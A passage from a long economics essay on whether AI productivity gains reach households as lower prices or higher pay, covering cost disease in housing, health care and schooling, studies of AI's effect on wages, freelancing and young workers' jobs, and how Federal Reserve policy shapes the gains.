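| All of the above | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| Pension and insurance contributions | 2% | 9% | 18% |
| Everything else | 38% | 39% | 36% |

AI has so far done little to lower prices in the first five categories, which make up 60% of spending in the lowest fifth of households and 45% in the highest. But most of that difference is because richer households pay more into pensions and Social Security. The share spent on everything else, such as groceries, cars and clothes, is nearly the same in all three groups.

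If AI cut the price of everything else by 10%, each group would save a similar share of its total spending, a little under 4%. That is about $1,300 a year for the lowest fifth, $2,600 for the middle and $5,400 for the highest. However, a price cut that large across so many goods is far beyond anything measured so far.

The newest figures suggest that housing is taking a larger share of household budgets. In 2025 average spending on shelter rose 8.0%, and spending on rented homes rose 10.8%, while consumer prices rose 2.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Housing's overall share of the average budget rose from 33.4% to 33.9%. Bank of America Institute's *Inside consumers’ wallets* (2025) found that lower-income households faced the highest inflation.

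Household budgets understate how much people depend on services whose productivity grows slowly. Health care takes only 7.9% of the average budget, less than half its share of the economy, because employers and governments pay most of the bill. Workers cover much of the employers' part through lower wages, and taxpayers cover the governments' part. Schools hardly appear in household budgets because governments pay for most of them. A productivity gain in a hospital or school could reach households as higher pay or lower taxes, even if their own spending on care or education doesn't change.

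### Why cheaper building may not mean cheaper rent

Housing differs from schooling and medicine because a home needs land. Building work may also suffer from cost disease, and robots could eventually fix that, but they can't create more land near the jobs people want.

Suppose homes in a city sell for $400,000, with $250,000 covering construction and $150,000 covering the site. Robots then cut the construction cost to $150,000. If planning rules still allow the same number of homes, buyers will still bid $400,000, and the price of the site will rise to $250,000, giving the landowner the whole saving. Buyers benefit only if cheaper construction leads to more homes, which requires permission to build on new sites or to build higher on old ones.

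Higher pay can go to landowners in the same way. Suppose tenants earn $4,000 a month and spend 35% of it, or $1,400, on rent. Their pay then rises 10%, and they still spend 35% on rent. If the city adds no homes, the average rent rises to $1,540, so landlords receive $140 of each tenant's $400 raise. If the city adds 5% more living space, the rent for the same amount of space as before rises only to about $1,467.

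What happens when the gain arrives as lower prices depends on how readily tenants accept other goods in place of living space. Suppose pay stays at $4,000 and AI cuts the price of everything except rent by 10%. The tenant saves $260 a month. With a fixed amount of housing, landlords end up with the following part of it:

| Elasticity between housing and other goods | Rise in monthly rent | Tenant keeps |
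|---|---|---|
| 0 | $260 | $0 |
| 0.5 | About $71 | About $189 |
| 1 | $0 | $260 |

Where housing supply is tight, rents could absorb a substantial part of the saving. They absorb all of it only in the extreme case where extra goods are useless without extra space, so the popular claim that landlords will take everything is too strong.

Housing has taken a growing share of poorer households' budgets. The share for the lowest-income fifth of households rose from 35.2% in 1989 to 40.4% in 2015, according to CEPR's *Majority of US Consumers Are Housing Cost Burdened*. CEPR describes these figures as shares of income, but they look like shares of total spending, since this group spends far more than its recorded income. Measured as a share of spending, housing rose further, to about 42% in 2024.

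About 65% of US households own their home, and rising land values don't raise the cost of a home they already own outright. Renters and young people who want to buy bear the cost.

### Whether AI can make care and teaching more productive

Baumol thought that attempts to hold down service costs were "merely palliatives" in the long run. He accepted that productivity in a service can rise for a decade, as it did in retailing when retailers introduced self-service and supermarkets, but argued that services don't make such gains year after year, as manufacturing does.

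Administration is probably the easiest place for AI to make a large one-off gain in health care. *The Transformative Potential for Price Transparency in Healthcare* cites a 2019 estimate that waste cost up to $935 billion a year, about a quarter of US health spending, with administrative complexity among the two largest causes. If AI eliminated all of that waste, which is very optimistic, and the cost of care then rose 2% a year faster than other prices, it would return to its original relative level in about 14 years. To overcome cost disease permanently, AI would have to keep reducing the hours of skilled work that each treatment needs.

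Evidence of this is still thin. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports gains within clinics from AI that writes notes, sorts patients by urgency and helps to read scans, but little effect on economy-wide figures. Since the end of 2023, employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan. Much of that hiring is due to an ageing population, so it doesn't prove that AI has failed to save labour. It is more worrying that health care productivity in Britain is still below its pre-pandemic level. A hospital that saves its doctors an hour of typing may treat no more patients if it is short of beds.

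The Harvard economist David Cutler is less pessimistic about medicine in general. Chicago Booth Review quotes him as objecting that cost disease applies to sectors without technological change, whereas "Health care has a lot of tech change." Much of that change has improved treatment rather than reduced its cost, and a price index that doesn't account for the improvement will overstate the rise in prices.

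#### How payment rules can stop savings from reaching patients

An insurer might pay a clinic $150 for a visit. If AI takes over the notes and saves the clinic $20 of a doctor's time, the fee stays at $150 until the insurer negotiates a new one. Until then, the clinic keeps the $20 or uses the time to see more patients, and patients gain only if their wait gets shorter.

Most of any saving from lower medical fees will reach patients only if insurance premiums fall, which depends on competition between insurers. In 2025 the average household spent $4,310 of its $6,470 health budget on insurance and only $1,260 on medical services. Its insurance spending rose 6.3% that year, while its spending on medical services hardly changed.

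US law also requires health insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, depending on the type of plan. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and spends $85 on care and $12 on administration, leaving $3 of profit. If AI cuts administration to $8, the insurer can keep the extra $4 and still comply.

Licensing can have a similar effect. If only a doctor may approve a prescription, an AI diagnosis that costs a few cents still requires a doctor's time, which becomes the main expense. The safety benefits may justify the requirement, but it means the bill falls by much less than the difference in cost between an AI diagnosis and a doctor's.

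#### Why cheaper teaching may not lower tuition

Past technology has changed teaching very little. Helland and Tabarrok observe that lecturers have moved from chalk to PowerPoint without any sign that students learn more or faster, even though computers have become far cheaper. An AI tutor might do better, because it can respond to each pupil individually.

AI saves a school money only if the school then employs fewer people per pupil. Parents may resist this, since many see small classes as a sign of quality. In a public school, any saving would go to taxpayers first.

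Students at a public college might not get the saving either. Suppose a year of education costs $20,000 per student, of which the student pays $15,000 and the state $5,000. If AI cuts that cost by $2,000, the state can reduce its contribution to $3,000 and leave the student's bill unchanged.

College also provides a degree, and Baumol noted that families will pay high fees because many attractive jobs require one. A student can already learn a great deal from a free chatbot, but it can't award a qualification that employers accept. Free teaching will put little pressure on tuition until employers recognise some other proof of skill. Families that pay for private tutoring could save much sooner, because they can switch to a chatbot without approval from a college or licensing board.

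### Who can afford dearer services

Baumol later argued that rising costs need not put health care and education out of reach. Services become more expensive because the rest of the economy has become more productive, so society as a whole can afford more of both goods and services. Helland and Tabarrok similarly regard some price increases as a sign of success. In the two-worker example, B accounts for 91% of spending after the tenfold improvement, but households buy 82% more of it than before.

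For the same reason, growth can be slow even after living standards have risen greatly. With an elasticity of 0.5, households in the example can become up to four times as well off. As they approach that limit, they spend nearly all their money on B, so further progress in A adds almost nothing to growth. Low growth in an economy with advanced AI could therefore mean that AI had done little, or that it had already made many things so cheap that they hardly count in total spending.

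Baumol's reply works for society as a whole, but a household can afford more expensive care only if its own income keeps up. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* raises the question of what can be done for poorer people who can't afford personal services as inequality grows. AI could make this problem worse if well-paid AI engineers bid up the pay of nannies and nurses while office clerks' pay falls. Clerks would then pay more for child care out of lower wages.

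Retirees can fall behind even when their pensions rise with consumer prices. Suppose care gets 2% more expensive every year and other prices don't change. If care makes up a tenth of the average budget, a pension linked to average prices rises only 0.2% in the first year, but a retiree who spends half her money on care needs 1% more to buy the same things. After 20 years, her pension buys about 16% less than it did at the start.

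Public services face the same problem, as Baumol warned in 1967 when he explained why city budgets kept growing even without waste or corruption. If a school's budget only keeps up with general prices while teachers' pay rises 2% a year faster, after ten years the school can afford 18% fewer teachers. If AI raises wages widely but does little for productivity in care and teaching, providing the same services will use up part of the budget improvement that Dynan and colleagues project.

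## Whether workers receive a share of the gains

Households can afford more expensive care and teaching only if their pay keeps up, and productivity gains can raise pay in three ways. An employer can share its extra profit with its staff, which economists call rent sharing. Rival firms can offer higher pay to attract workers who have become more productive. Households that benefit from the gains can also spend more, which raises demand for labour across the economy, including at firms that do not use AI.

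Competing employers will bid up wages only for workers who offer something scarce. If a chatbot makes an accountant 10% faster, but any other accountant could learn to use it in a week, a competing firm has little reason to offer that accountant higher pay.

Comparing pay at firms that use AI with pay at firms that don't can detect rent sharing, and perhaps bidding, but it would miss a general rise in labour demand because that raises pay at both.

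### What workers received when their employer won a patent

A valuable patent can make a firm much more profitable without changing the wider market for its workers, so patents are a good test of whether firms share extra profits with workers. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) linked US patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and their employees. It compared firms whose first application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose first application it initially rejected. Among firms that applied in the same year and technical field, the two groups had similar trends before the decision.

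Most patents are worth little, so the researchers used stock market reactions to other companies' patents to predict which applications would be valuable. For applications in the top fifth by predicted value, an initial approval raised the firm's surplus (wages plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker per year and average pay by about $3,700. Patents with low predicted value had no detectable effect on pay or profits.

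Overall, workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. Those who had been at the firm since the year of the application received 61 cents, or 48 cents excluding inventors. Their pay rose by about $7,800 a year, or 11%. Most of the gains went to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale. Starting pay for new hires did not change.

Kline and colleagues attribute this to the cost of replacing experienced workers. They estimate that losing one costs such a firm about as much as a new hire earns in a year, so it shares some of its profit to keep them. The groups that received the largest raises also became the most likely to stay.

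In the $100 example, if the AI fee is $2 and the price doesn't change, wages and profit together fall from $75 to $73 per unit, but the firm needs a fifth less labour. For the same amount of labour, wages and profit together therefore rise from $75 to about $91. If workers received 29% of that increase, hourly pay would rise by about 8%. Wages per unit would still fall from $60 to about $52, because the firm pays for fewer hours.

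Employers will probably share less extra profit with workers from AI than from a patent. A patent keeps rivals out for years, whereas rivals can usually buy the same AI, and competition then passes some of the extra profit to customers. AI may also make experienced workers easier to replace, giving employers less reason to share. The firms in the patent study had a median of 17 employees, and bigger employers may behave differently.

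### Whether US pay still follows productivity

Between 1973 and 2016, US labour productivity rose by 75%, while the median worker's pay and benefits rose by 11% after inflation. Economists disagree about whether this means productivity no longer raises ordinary workers' pay.

Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, argue that productivity could still be pushing pay up even as the gap between the two widens, because something else, such as foreign competition or weaker unions, could be holding pay down. They therefore tested whether pay grew faster in periods when productivity grew faster. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank whose data they used, replied with its own version of the test for production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about 80% of private-sector employees.

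| Workers and period | Extra pay growth for each extra point of productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Median worker, since 1973 | 0.7 to 1 point |
| Average of all workers, since 1973 | 0.7 to 1 point |
| Average of all workers, since 2000 | 0.4 to 0.8 points |
| Production and non-supervisory workers, since 1973 | 0.4 to 0.7 points |
| The same workers, EPI's test allowing for the unemployment rate | 0.5 points |
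| The same workers, EPI's test without the late 1990s | 0.3 points, possibly chance |

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. EPI accepts that higher productivity may raise pay if nothing else changes, but points out that other things did change. Unemployment averaged about 1.8 percentage points higher in 1975–2014 than in 1950–73, and high unemployment makes it harder for workers to demand raises. EPI also blames weak protection for unions and a federal minimum wage that did not keep up with inflation or productivity. It objects mainly to the idea that raising productivity would be enough. In a 2018 version of *Productivity and Pay*, Stansbury and Summers concluded that faster productivity growth would probably raise median pay almost one for one. Both sides published new papers on the dispute in *International Productivity Monitor* in 2021.

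Productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 1973 to 2016. If each point of productivity growth added 0.7 to 1 point to median pay growth, productivity alone would have raised median pay by 0.9% to 1.3% a year. Median pay actually rose by about 0.25% a year, so other forces must have reduced median pay growth by 0.7 to 1.1 points. If AI added half a point to annual productivity growth, the resulting increase in pay growth would be smaller than that reduction. Workers would be better off than without AI, but their pay could still grow slowly.

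Stansbury and Summers found that faster productivity growth did not widen the gap between average and median pay, which is evidence against blaming technology for that gap. They also found little connection between productivity growth and labour's share of income, except since 2000. These results from past decades may be a poor guide to AI if it replaces more labour than earlier technologies did.

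### How much of the time saved reached Danish workers' pay

The most detailed evidence on chatbots and pay comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting, teaching and office work. The researchers linked the survey answers to official payroll records of each worker's monthly earnings and hours before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

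By late 2024, about 43% of employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots and only 6% banned them. Where employers did nothing to promote the tools, 41% of workers had used them at work, compared with 93% where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and offered training.

Pay changed by about the same amount for chatbot users as for similar colleagues who didn't use chatbots. The users did earn more, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% otherwise, but according to payroll records they already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

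*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that users saved 2.8% of their working hours on average, but only about 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached their earnings. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that time is worth $1,680, of which about $50 to $118 would become extra pay.

The 2025 version used payroll records up to June 2024 and ruled out average effects on earnings of more than 1%. The 2026 update extended the records to December 2024, again found an effect of about zero, and ruled out average effects of more than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. The results were similar for software developers, who negotiate their own pay, and for teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements. Among users, 97.7%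 said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

The 3% to 7% estimate is less certain than it looks because the time savings are small. If users save 2.8% of their hours, a pay effect of up to 1% means they could receive up to about a third of the gain. The payroll records are therefore strong evidence that workers did not receive the full value of the time they saved, but weaker evidence of how much they did receive.

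#### Where the saved time went

About 85% of users spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. Checking AI's output and making sure its use follows the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. Many teachers, including some who have never used a chatbot, now spend time detecting chatbot-written homework. This work may be necessary, but it doesn't give the employer more to sell.

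Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, or accept the same pay because the work has become easier. An employer may not know that a chatbot has saved its staff an hour.

Changing occupation was the main exception. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, especially IT support and office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Only about 3 of the 12 points came from moving to better-paid occupations. The faster growth could mean that chatbots help people do jobs they would otherwise lack the skills for, which would be an example of rival employers bidding for more productive workers. But most of the workers in the comparison group didn't change occupation, and people often change jobs for better pay.

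The study can't rule out a rise in general labour demand that lifted everyone's pay. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, partly because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. But non-users would find it hard to tell if cheaper services elsewhere in the economy had slightly increased demand for their work. The records also end in December 2024, before many firms began using AI agents. "Two years in, those changes have not yet surfaced in workers' paychecks", Humlum says in RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the research.

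### Higher wages at European firms that use AI

A study of European firms is more encouraging. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues linked a survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 US firms to the firms' accounts. They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4% without reducing employment in the short run. They also report higher wages at firms that adopted AI.

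A successful firm may buy AI and raise pay at the same time, even if the AI did not cause the raise. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched each EU firm with US firms of the same size and in the same sector that invested, innovated and raised money in similar ways. They then used the share of those US firms that had adopted AI to predict whether the EU firm would adopt it. An EU firm's own success should not affect AI adoption by US firms, so the prediction depends more on how useful AI is to that kind of firm than on how well the EU firm is doing. The method can still mislead if that kind of firm was doing well in both the EU and the US for reasons unrelated to AI.

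Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% gain to workers having more equipment or software. Firms have to pay for these, so not all of the gain is available to share. Medium and large firms gained the most and were also more likely to use AI. About 45% of large firms had adopted it, compared with 24% of small ones.

The Danish and European results may differ because they measure different things. The European survey counts big data analytics as well as AI, and covers firms that may have invested heavily in both, whereas the Danish study concerns chatbots that a worker can start using for free. The Danish pay gap also predated the chatbots, so any pay comparison between firms that use AI and firms that don't calls for caution. Highfill and Samuels's American industry data are less favourable to workers, since they suggest that income shifted from wages to capital in industries that use AI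 heavily.

### When a lower price is also lower pay

When a business hires a freelancer to translate a brochure, the price it pays is the freelancer's income. If AI makes the business willing to pay $60 instead of $100, the $40 it saves comes out of the freelancer's income. The business may pass its saving on to customers, but the economy as a whole gains little until the freelancer finds other work.

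Such changes appear quickly in freelancing because clients choose a worker and agree on a price for each job. An employee's pay may be negotiated only once a year, and it covers many tasks that AI may not be able to do.

#### Three cents of AI for each dollar of freelance work

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, measured this shift using payment data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The study followed Ramp customers that were already paying for freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. More than half of those using the sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Across the firms in the data, the sites' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

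Stevens then compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelancers. At the firms that had relied on them most, each $1 drop in freelance spending came with only $0.03 of extra spending on AI. In the next group, the figure was $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two.

The sharp fall in freelance spending is better established than the size of the saving, and the data don't show that AI does $1 of freelance work for 3 cents. A firm that spent an unusually large share of its budget on freelancers in one quarter may have had a temporary project, in which case its spending would have fallen anyway. Stevens found that the most exposed firms' freelance spending was already changing differently from other firms' before ChatGPT. The data also leave out Google's and Microsoft's AI products and the time a firm's own staff spend using AI to do the work.

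#### Fewer contracts and cheaper freelancers

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracks 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After the release of ChatGPT, the number of contracts in translation, the category most exposed to AI, fell about 7% compared with categories where AI could do almost nothing. In the last four quarters of the study, the difference was 9.6%.

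Clients in exposed categories also became less willing to pay for experience, and freelancers whose profiles, qualifications and reviews had previously won them more work lost part of that advantage. Demand also moved towards freelancers who charged less. This shift was too small to distinguish from chance over the whole period but was clear in the last four quarters, when the gap in demand between expensive and cheap freelancers narrowed by an extra 7.9%. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients now expect AI to make different freelancers' work more alike.

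Clients can pay less in this way without any freelancer cutting their rate. Suppose clients hire six translators at $50 each and four at $30, for a total of $420. If two of the $50 jobs go to $30 translators instead, the total falls to $380. Clients save $40 and translators as a group earn $40 less, because the more expensive translators lose $100 and the cheaper ones gain $60.

Siddiq and Zhang saw the freelancers' rates only once, in March 2026, so their study doesn't show whether individual freelancers lowered them. It also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by then, so it may understate the losses. They cite a 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou that measured earnings directly and found that both work and income fell for freelancers in exposed occupations. Stevens cites research that found demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as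 building chatbots held steady or grew.

### Why missing hires may not lower average pay

When employers need less labour, they can also hire fewer people instead of cutting pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied young American workers using records from the payroll company ADP. According to *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% after the release of ChatGPT. By August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment in this group 19% below that of their peers. Employment of more experienced workers was broadly stable, and wages changed little.

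Early-career employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The share of early-career workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces encouraging chatbot use could explain at most 0.14 points, or about a quarter, of that fall. They mention a weaker economy as another possible cause and cite research suggesting that exposed jobs were already declining before ChatGPT. Employers might also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

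Kharazian and colleagues found faster hiring at American firms that spent heavily on AI. They linked Ramp's payment data to employment histories from online profiles for 21,559 firms. In the two years after adopting AI, firms in the top third for AI spending per employee had 10.2% higher employment than similar firms that had not yet adopted it, and 12.0% higher entry-level employment. Firms that spent less on AI had no significant change in employment.

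Comparing early adopters with later ones gives stronger evidence than comparing users with non-users, but a firm may buy AI because it is about to expand. Ramp's customers are also unlikely to be typical of American employers. Among sectors, the gains were clearest in information businesses.

Young people can have fewer jobs in exposed occupations even while firms that use AI hire more of them. If one marketing agency adopts AI and takes clients from three others, it may add five junior staff while its rivals cut ten between them. A study comparing firms would find that the adopter grew, while one comparing occupations would find that marketing lost five junior jobs. The effect on employment may also vary with firm size. In the survey of US finance chiefs, Baslandze and colleagues found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest growth.

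If AI reduces hiring, average pay can be a misleading guide to how workers are doing. Suppose a firm has eight experienced employees on $60,000 and two juniors on $40,000, so average pay is $56,000. The juniors leave and the firm uses AI instead of replacing them. Average pay rises by 7% to $60,000, though nobody has received a raise and the wage bill has fallen by 14%. The average also leaves out the people the firm would otherwise have hired.

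Comparing the same workers over time avoids this false increase, but it misses people who never got a job in the occupations being studied. The Danish earnings comparison, for example, covers only people who were working in an exposed occupation in 2024. Those who couldn't find such work may take jobs in shops or care homes and hold down pay there, an effect that a study of office workers would not measure.

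Total pay divided by the working-age population, including people without jobs, would capture more of this loss. US hourly compensation rose about 2.9% in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers only paid hours, so it can't show whether young people are finding work.

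## How monetary policy changes the form and timing of the gains

The value of a 2.9% raise depends on inflation, which the central bank influences more than AI does over several years. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets short-term interest rates, which affect how much households and firms borrow and spend. Extra spending raises both money incomes and prices. The Fed can therefore largely decide whether a productivity gain reaches people as higher pay or lower prices.

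### Rising incomes or falling prices

The accounting identity for productivity gains implies that if TFP grows 2% a year, wages and returns on capital rise on average 2 percentage points a year faster than prices. A central bank can hold prices steady while money incomes rise 2%, or hold money incomes steady while prices fall 2%. If it aims for 2% inflation, money incomes rise about 4%.

The table follows one worker for ten years under each policy, assuming that wages and the return on capital grow at the same rate.

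| After ten years | Steady prices | Steady money incomes | 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of goods that cost $100 at the start | $100 | $82 | $122 |
| Pay, from $60,000 at the start | $73,100 | $60,000 | $89,200 |
| What that pay buys, at starting prices | $73,100 | $73,100 | $73,100 |
| What a fixed $20,000 pension buys, at starting prices | $20,000 | $24,400 | $16,400 |
| Fixed mortgage payment of $1,400 a month, as a share of pay | 23% | 28% | 19% |

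The worker's real pay rises 22% in every case. A retiree whose pension is fixed in dollars shares in the gain only if prices fall. Borrowers do best under inflation because their pay grows while their loan payments stay the same. Their lenders lose as much as the borrowers gain from inflation.

Much of this transfer disappears if both sides expect the change. A 6% loan with 2% inflation costs the borrower 4% in real terms, and so does a 2% loan when prices fall 2% a year. The people who gain or lose most are those who signed long contracts before anyone expected the change.

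### What an inflation target does to cheaper goods

The Fed aims for 2% inflation in the PCE price index. Kevin Warsh, who became its chairman in May 2026, called this "a firm, fixed target" in his August speech at Jackson Hole (Warsh 2026, *In Our Time*).

If AI cuts the price of a quarter of what households buy by 4% a year, all other prices must rise 4% a year for the average to rise 2%. The Fed keeps interest rates low enough for spending to push the average up by that much. That quarter becomes nearly 8% cheaper each year relative to everything else, while the overall cost of living rises as fast as it would have without AI.

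The "massively deflationary" AI that Sam Altman describes would therefore lower the general price level only if central banks missed their inflation targets for years. This weakens one of the main arguments for passing on the gains through lower prices, which is that they reach people with no wages or shares. If the Fed meets its target, a retired renter's Social Security benefit rises about 2% a year with or without AI and buys the same average basket as before. She gains if she spends a larger share of her budget than most people on things AI makes cheaper, or if she uses free services that the price index doesn't count.

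### Selgin's case for letting prices fall

The economist George Selgin's proposal would let that retiree share the gain. In *Less Than Zero* (1997), he proposed that the price level should fall when productivity rises, and rise when productivity drops, as it might after a bad harvest. The central bank would try to stabilize total spending rather than prices.

Selgin argues that letting the average price fall as productivity rises would require fewer price changes. If AI halves the cost of translation, the price of translation has to fall under any policy. To keep the average price steady, many other prices and wages would also have to rise, which takes time and negotiation. He also worries that a central bank fighting a harmless fall in prices will create too much credit. Profits then rise before wages catch up, and investors wrongly expect the boom to last. He thinks this happened in the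 1920s.

He argues that his policy doesn't make debts harder to repay than borrowers expected, because their money incomes don't fall. Lenders share in unexpected productivity gains and losses.

That works for the average borrower in an economy that has always followed the policy. But American households have taken out 30-year mortgages expecting 2% inflation and the pay rises that go with it. In the table, the mortgage would take 28% of the worker's pay after ten years, instead of 19% at 2% inflation. The federal government would also owe more in real terms than it expected, and taxpayers would cover the difference. Announcing the policy long in advance would protect new borrowers but do little for existing ones.

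Wages are a bigger problem, because employers rarely cut pay in money terms. The economist Truman Bewley interviewed American employers during the recession of the early 1990s and found that they avoided pay cuts mostly because they feared damaging morale. Under Selgin's policy the average money wage is roughly flat, so pay has to fall in some jobs whenever it rises in others. Suppose clerks' pay needs to fall 3% a year relative to the average because AI can do more of their work. If average pay is growing 4%, clerks can still get a 1% raise, but if it is flat, their employer has to cut their pay by 3% every year or lay some of them off.

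AI probably makes this objection stronger, because it could cut some workers' pay and raise others' as sharply as in Jackson and Kanik's example.

Falling prices also leave the central bank less room to fight a recession. If the neutral rate (the real interest rate at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy) is 1% and prices fall 2% a year, the central bank would have to set its interest rate at −1% to keep policy neutral. Central banks can't push rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead.

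### Harmless and harmful deflation

Deflation has a bad reputation because of the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1933, US consumer prices fell by about a quarter and total money income fell by almost half. Borrowers owed as many dollars as before but had far fewer to repay them with. In 1933 the economist Irving Fisher described how this could become a cycle, as indebted people sold assets to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and made the remaining debts harder to repay.

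Prices in the United States also fell by somewhere between 1% and 2% a year from the mid-1870s to 1896, while output grew quickly as railways, steel and mechanised farming cut costs. Selgin's policy is meant to produce this kind of deflation, in which prices fall because goods cost less to make, while money incomes hold up.

*Deflation and Depression* (Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, 2004) covers 17 countries over more than a century. Outside the Great Depression, it counts 73 episodes of deflation, 65 of them without a depression. In a 2015 study of 38 economies over about 140 years, Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements similarly found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, and a stronger one between falling property prices and slow growth.

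This is good evidence that falling prices don't automatically cause a depression. It is weaker evidence that a modern economy could switch to them safely, since many of the largely harmless episodes come from a time when few families had 30-year mortgages. Even then, falling crop prices hurt American farmers with debts, who were angry enough to back William Jennings Bryan's 1896 presidential campaign, which promised to create more money by coining silver.

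### Why good news can raise inflation

No major central bank plans to adopt Selgin's policy. Central bankers disagree about whether AI will make a 2% inflation target easier or harder to meet, which depends on how long people expect the productivity gain to last.

A one-off gain in productivity lowers firms' costs. If nobody expects further gains, households and firms have little reason to change their plans, so prices rise more slowly and the central bank can cut interest rates.

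People and firms spend more now when they expect productivity gains to continue. A couple who expect their pay to be much higher in five years may buy a bigger house today. A firm that expects AI to transform its business may start building data centres. The economy can't yet produce more, so the extra spending pushes up prices. The neutral rate rises because it takes a higher interest rate to get people and firms to delay spending.

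*The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy*, a Chicago Fed paper by Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues (2026), quantifies this using a simple model of the economy. The paper adds 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth for ten years and varies only what people expect.

| What people expect | What the central bank does | Inflation | Interest rate it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth will return to normal next quarter, every quarter | Follows the neutral rate, which stays the same | Falls | About 0.75 points lower |
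| The whole ten-year surge | Follows the neutral rate, which rises | Falls about as much | About 0.5 points higher |
| The whole ten-year surge | Waits until it sees inflation or overheating | Much higher than if it had followed the neutral rate | Ends up higher than if it had acted early |

The first two rows show almost the same inflation and output, so nearly all of the 1.25-point difference in interest rates must come from the neutral rate. A central bank could therefore see inflation falling because of AI and still need to raise rates.

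The Chicago economists also tested two objections from Fed governor Christopher Waller, who doubted that people spend much of their future income in advance. They made households slow to change their habits and assumed that about a third of consumers spend whatever they earn and cannot borrow. The main result held under both changes. Even when 99% of consumers lived this way, the other 1% were enough to move the neutral rate. This reflects the simplicity of the model more than the robustness of the result, and the economists accept that including households with most of their wealth tied up in a home might overturn it.

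### Optimism about AI as news

In the Chicago simulations, productivity starts rising at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) examines a case closer to the present, in which people are convinced that a boom is coming but it hasn't started. It models this as what economists call a news shock, in which households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in a year.

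For the first year, news of a coming productivity gain has the same effect as any other surge in demand. Households spend part of the raise they expect, firms invest a little more, and output and inflation both rise above normal, so the Fed raises rates. If the gain then arrives on schedule, the economy can produce more, inflation falls back towards 2% and the Fed can cut rates.

The results are worse if the Fed accommodates the optimism by leaving its policy rate unchanged. Output and inflation jump much more in the first year. When the productivity gain arrives, it raises the neutral rate, so the unchanged policy rate becomes more stimulative when stimulus is least needed. Inflation therefore stays above target despite the productivity gain.

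If the gain never comes, the first three quarters look the same, because nobody yet knows that the news was false. In the fourth quarter, growth in output and investment drops sharply. Inflation stays high because the earlier spending has pushed prices up and no extra supply has arrived, so the Fed has to keep rates high even though the economy is weak.

The model takes productivity as given, so it leaves out one argument for low rates, which is that cheap borrowing might help firms adopt AI sooner and bring the gains forward. The St. Louis economists acknowledge this. But borrowing costs seem unlikely to be holding back the current boom. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that all of the 2025 growth in capital and research spending at listed US firms came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. Those firms are among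 the least likely to struggle for funding.

### The dispute between central bankers

Before he became Fed chairman, Warsh argued that an AI productivity boom could hold down inflation and let interest rates fall, and he compared it to the internet boom, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026). The strongest argument for his view is that the Fed observes spending and output directly but has to guess how much the economy could produce. If AI has raised that limit and the Fed hasn't noticed, it will mistake healthy growth for overheating and raise rates, putting people out of work unnecessarily. Warsh told Congress in July that if AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, "there'll be more wages", FedScoop reported.

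Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, calls himself an optimist about AI but wants evidence first. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem (2026) reported his staff's estimate of a 25% chance that the US economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate comes from a statistical method that sorts past decades into periods of fast and slow growth and compares the latest data with each. He pointed out that data centres and rising share prices are already adding to demand.

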